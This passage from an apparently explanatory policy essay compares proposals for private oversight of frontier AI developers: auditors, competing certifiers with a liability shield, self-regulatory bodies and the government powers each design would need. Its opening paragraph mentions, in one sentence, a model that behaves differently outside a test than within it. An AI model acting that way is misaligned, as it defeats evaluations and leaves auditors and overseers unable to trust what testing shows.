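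Accounting still compares well with AI safety today, where companies write their own standards and decide what outsiders can see. But an accountant can confirm a company's cash balance with its bank, while no outside source can yet confirm whether a model would behave differently outside a test. An AI auditor's opinion would therefore deserve less confidence, even if the auditor did everything right.

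### Competing certifiers and a shield from lawsuits

Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation, suggested a more market-based version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, the government would authorise and oversee several private certifiers, and developers could choose one or none. If a developer met its certifier's heightened standard of care, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could no longer sue it for damages under ordinary injury law.

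Ball wants several certifiers because nobody knows which approach works best. One might inspect a company continuously, while another might rely on automatic monitoring. If there were only one body, like FINRA, its mistakes would affect the whole industry. Certifiers could also change their methods faster than an agency could change its rules, and help developers share safety information without breaking antitrust law.

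If certifiers compete and developers choose among them, the most lenient one may win the most customers, a danger that credit ratings illustrate. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and a government that authorises certifiers can also withdraw its approval. But to do that before an accident, it would need people who could recognise a bad certifier.

The bargain works only if developers fear lawsuits. A company that expects to pay $200 million a year for harm caused by customers' misuse will probably join if certification costs $50 million. If courts usually blame the customer and the company expects to pay only $20 million, it will stay out. American courts have not settled who is liable for such harm, so nobody knows how much the shield is worth. The shield would clearly hurt victims, since a hospital patient who might have won compensation from the developer would lose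 that chance.

Bessent rejected the general idea of a "liability shield" in September. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Bessent cited the Hugging Face attack as an example of something OpenAI's management was responsible for. Ball's shield would not have covered that attack, because no customer misused anything. Bessent and Ball disagree about whether developers should be liable when criminals use their products, but they may agree that developers should be liable when they lose control of those products themselves.

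### Binding a developer that refuses

Every one of these designs can start with volunteers. None can bind a company that says no unless a government lends it some power.

| Design | What volunteers can do | What the government must add |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Share models before release | A ban on deploying frontier models that have not passed, and an antitrust exemption for slowdowns |
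| Nguyen and colleagues' three bodies | Sign agreements on money and access | A legal right to test models, including internal ones, and an official who can act on the results |
| Thomas's SRO | Write testing guidelines together | Compulsory membership, binding rules, a compulsory levy and penalties |
| Gadinis's accounting model | Adopt a standard and hire auditors | A duty to follow the standard and publish an independent audit, and a regulator that can ban bad auditors |
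| Ball's certifiers | Join in return for legal protection | A law that limits victims' right to sue, and compulsory certification if everyone has to join |

The government could apply some pressure before Congress acts. Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act to let developers cooperate without antitrust liability. The act's provision on such agreements is permanent, so it would remain in force even if Congress let the government's information-gathering power lapse. Agencies could also buy AI only from companies that followed the resulting standards. This purchasing rule wouldn't sway a developer with enough private customers, or one the government had already stopped buying from, as happened to Anthropic in 2026.

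Governments made accounting standards compulsory by requiring publicly traded companies to follow them. The same rule for AI standards would now cover Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, but a developer with patient investors could avoid it by staying private. The FRONTIER Act would directly require the largest developers to use a licensed verifier. These verifiers resemble Ball's certifiers, except that using Ball's would be voluntary. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but auditors do not yet have a common standard to apply.

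The law also limits the public power a private body can exercise. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind the horse-racing SRO because the FTC could not change the SRO's rules, and Congress quickly gave the FTC that power. In 2024 another appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body would face the same problem in an emergency. If it discovered that a model was helping people attack hospitals, it might have to wait for its supervisor before ordering the developer to stop. Congress would do better to give the emergency power to the supervisor and let the private body supply the evidence.

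Foreign models are harder still. Thomas would forbid American cloud companies from hosting one unless the SRO had certified the version they offered. For models whose weights anyone can download, the supervisor would keep a public list of tested versions, and a company that used one would have to swear that it had not weakened the safeguards. These rules would cover most businesses, but they would not stop a determined person from downloading the weights and running the model at home.
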